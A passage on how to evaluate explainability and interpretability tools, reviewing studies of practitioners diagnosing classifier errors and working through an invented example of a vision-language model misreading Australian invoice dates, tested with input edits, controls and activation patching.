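Early studies with developers show why the second condition matters. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow, a workflow that groups an image classifier's errors by visual features. It reports each group's error rate and its share of all errors. One classifier got 31% of purse images wrong, and 42% of those without a clear buckle. This group contained 64% of the errors but also, by calculation from these figures, 47% of the images, so a missing buckle only modestly predicts an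 error.

Fourteen practitioners at Microsoft used Barlow. All of them could describe the visual feature behind at least one of the two sets of errors they saw, and many suggested remedies, most often collecting more varied images. The study didn't test the remedies. Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. The features came from a separate network, so the classifier might not have used them.

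In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) could check practitioners' diagnoses because they had planted the faults themselves. For example, their bird classifier recognised gila woodpeckers by the cacti in the pictures, and pine grosbeaks by the red colour that only the males have. Twelve of the 18 practitioners diagnosed faults correctly using heat maps and written summaries of the classifier's features.

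Some of the other participants formed a theory from very few images and never tested it. One decided that the classifier relied too much on colour and looked only for examples that confirmed this. Participants also tended to overlook right answers that the classifier had reached for bad reasons until the researchers pointed them out. The study had no matched group working without the explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped.

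A suitable task for lay users is to predict which new inputs the system will get wrong. Asking them how convincing an explanation is would be easier but much less useful, as the plausibility ratings for GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations showed.

AI agents now do much of the judging because they can assess thousands of claims cheaply. The result can depend heavily on which agent researchers choose. In the CHIVE test, the natural-language autoencoder made Gemini-3.1-Pro's predictions much worse but barely affected Claude Opus 4.8's. Researchers should therefore test several agents, each with and without the tool. They should also limit all the agents to the same information apart from the tool's output, because an agent that can rerun the model on edited prompts may find the cause by experiment, whether or not the tool helps.

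### A worked example: dates on invoices

Suppose a company uses a vision-language model to copy dates from scanned invoices into its accounts. An Australian supplier writes 04/03/2026, meaning 4 March, and the model records 3 April. The company has records of 240 such errors, each from a different supplier. Before running any tool, researchers set aside 120 of them for the final test.

On the other 120, a feature-attribution tool often highlights the dollar signs. The researchers hypothesize that dollar signs in the input lead the model to read dates in the American order, with the month first. They also list three alternative explanations: the model may misread the digits in the scan, understand the date but write it in the wrong order, or read every ambiguous date month-first, whatever else is on the page.

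Each edit must leave the correct answer unchanged and, ideally, alter only one thing. Painting over the dollar signs is better than replacing "$" with "AUD", which would remove a possible American cue but also add an Australian one. As a control, the researchers paint over marks of the same size elsewhere on the invoice.

They commit to rejecting any of the first three causes in the table below unless its edit corrects at least 30 percentage points more errors than the control. They will reject the fourth cause as a full explanation if painting over the dollar signs passes that test. These are the invented results on the 120 held-out errors:

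| Proposed cause | Edit | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar signs suggest an American date | Paint over the dollar signs | 84 of 120 |
| The model misreads the digits | Supply the invoice as typed text | 8 of 120 |
| The model writes the date in the wrong order | Ask for the month in words | 5 of 120 |
| The model always reads the month first | None, since nothing outside the date should matter | Not applicable |
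| None (control) | Paint over other marks | 6 of 120 |

Painting over the dollar signs corrected 70% of the errors (95% interval: 61% to 77%), compared with 5% for the control. None of the three rival explanations accounts for the errors in general. The researchers should also add dollar signs to day-first invoices that have none and that the model reads correctly. If many of those answers become wrong, while adding other marks has little effect, then adding dollar signs can cause the error, just as removing them can correct it.

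Dollar signs may play no part in the 36 remaining errors, or a second cue, such as an American bank's logo, may be enough to cause them on its own. Painting over both cues on the same invoices would help separate these possibilities.

This result does not yet show that the tool helped. Suppose ten engineers see the same failed invoices without the heat maps, and eight of them also suspect the dollar signs. The tool could then have raised the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, even though its explanation was right.

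A claim about components needs another experiment. Suppose a second tool proposes that 12 attention heads carry information about the dollar signs to the date. The researchers rerun each failed invoice, but replace those heads' activations with the ones they have when the dollar signs are painted over. If the claim is right, this patch should correct most of the same 84 errors and few of the other 36. If it corrects all 120, that would suggest it pushes the model towards day-first dates in general. If it corrects no more errors than patching 12 random heads does, that would count against the claim, unless other heads carry the same information, which the researchers could test by patching those heads together with the 12.

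American invoices provide a further test because their dollar signs should help the model read ambiguous dates correctly. The same patch should therefore make the model misread some of the ambiguous dates it had got right. An engineer repairing the model would want a low break rate, but here the explanation predicts a high one. The model should still correctly read dates with the month written out, such as "4 March 2026", on every invoice. If it doesn't, the patch is probably damaging the model.

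Even if all these predictions succeed, the researchers have tested only an input cause and a claim about components. They might suspect that the model learned the habit from training documents in which dollar signs usually appeared beside American-format dates. To test that, they could train two copies of a smaller model on documents that differ only in how often dollar signs appear beside such dates, then compare how the copies read the same invoices.
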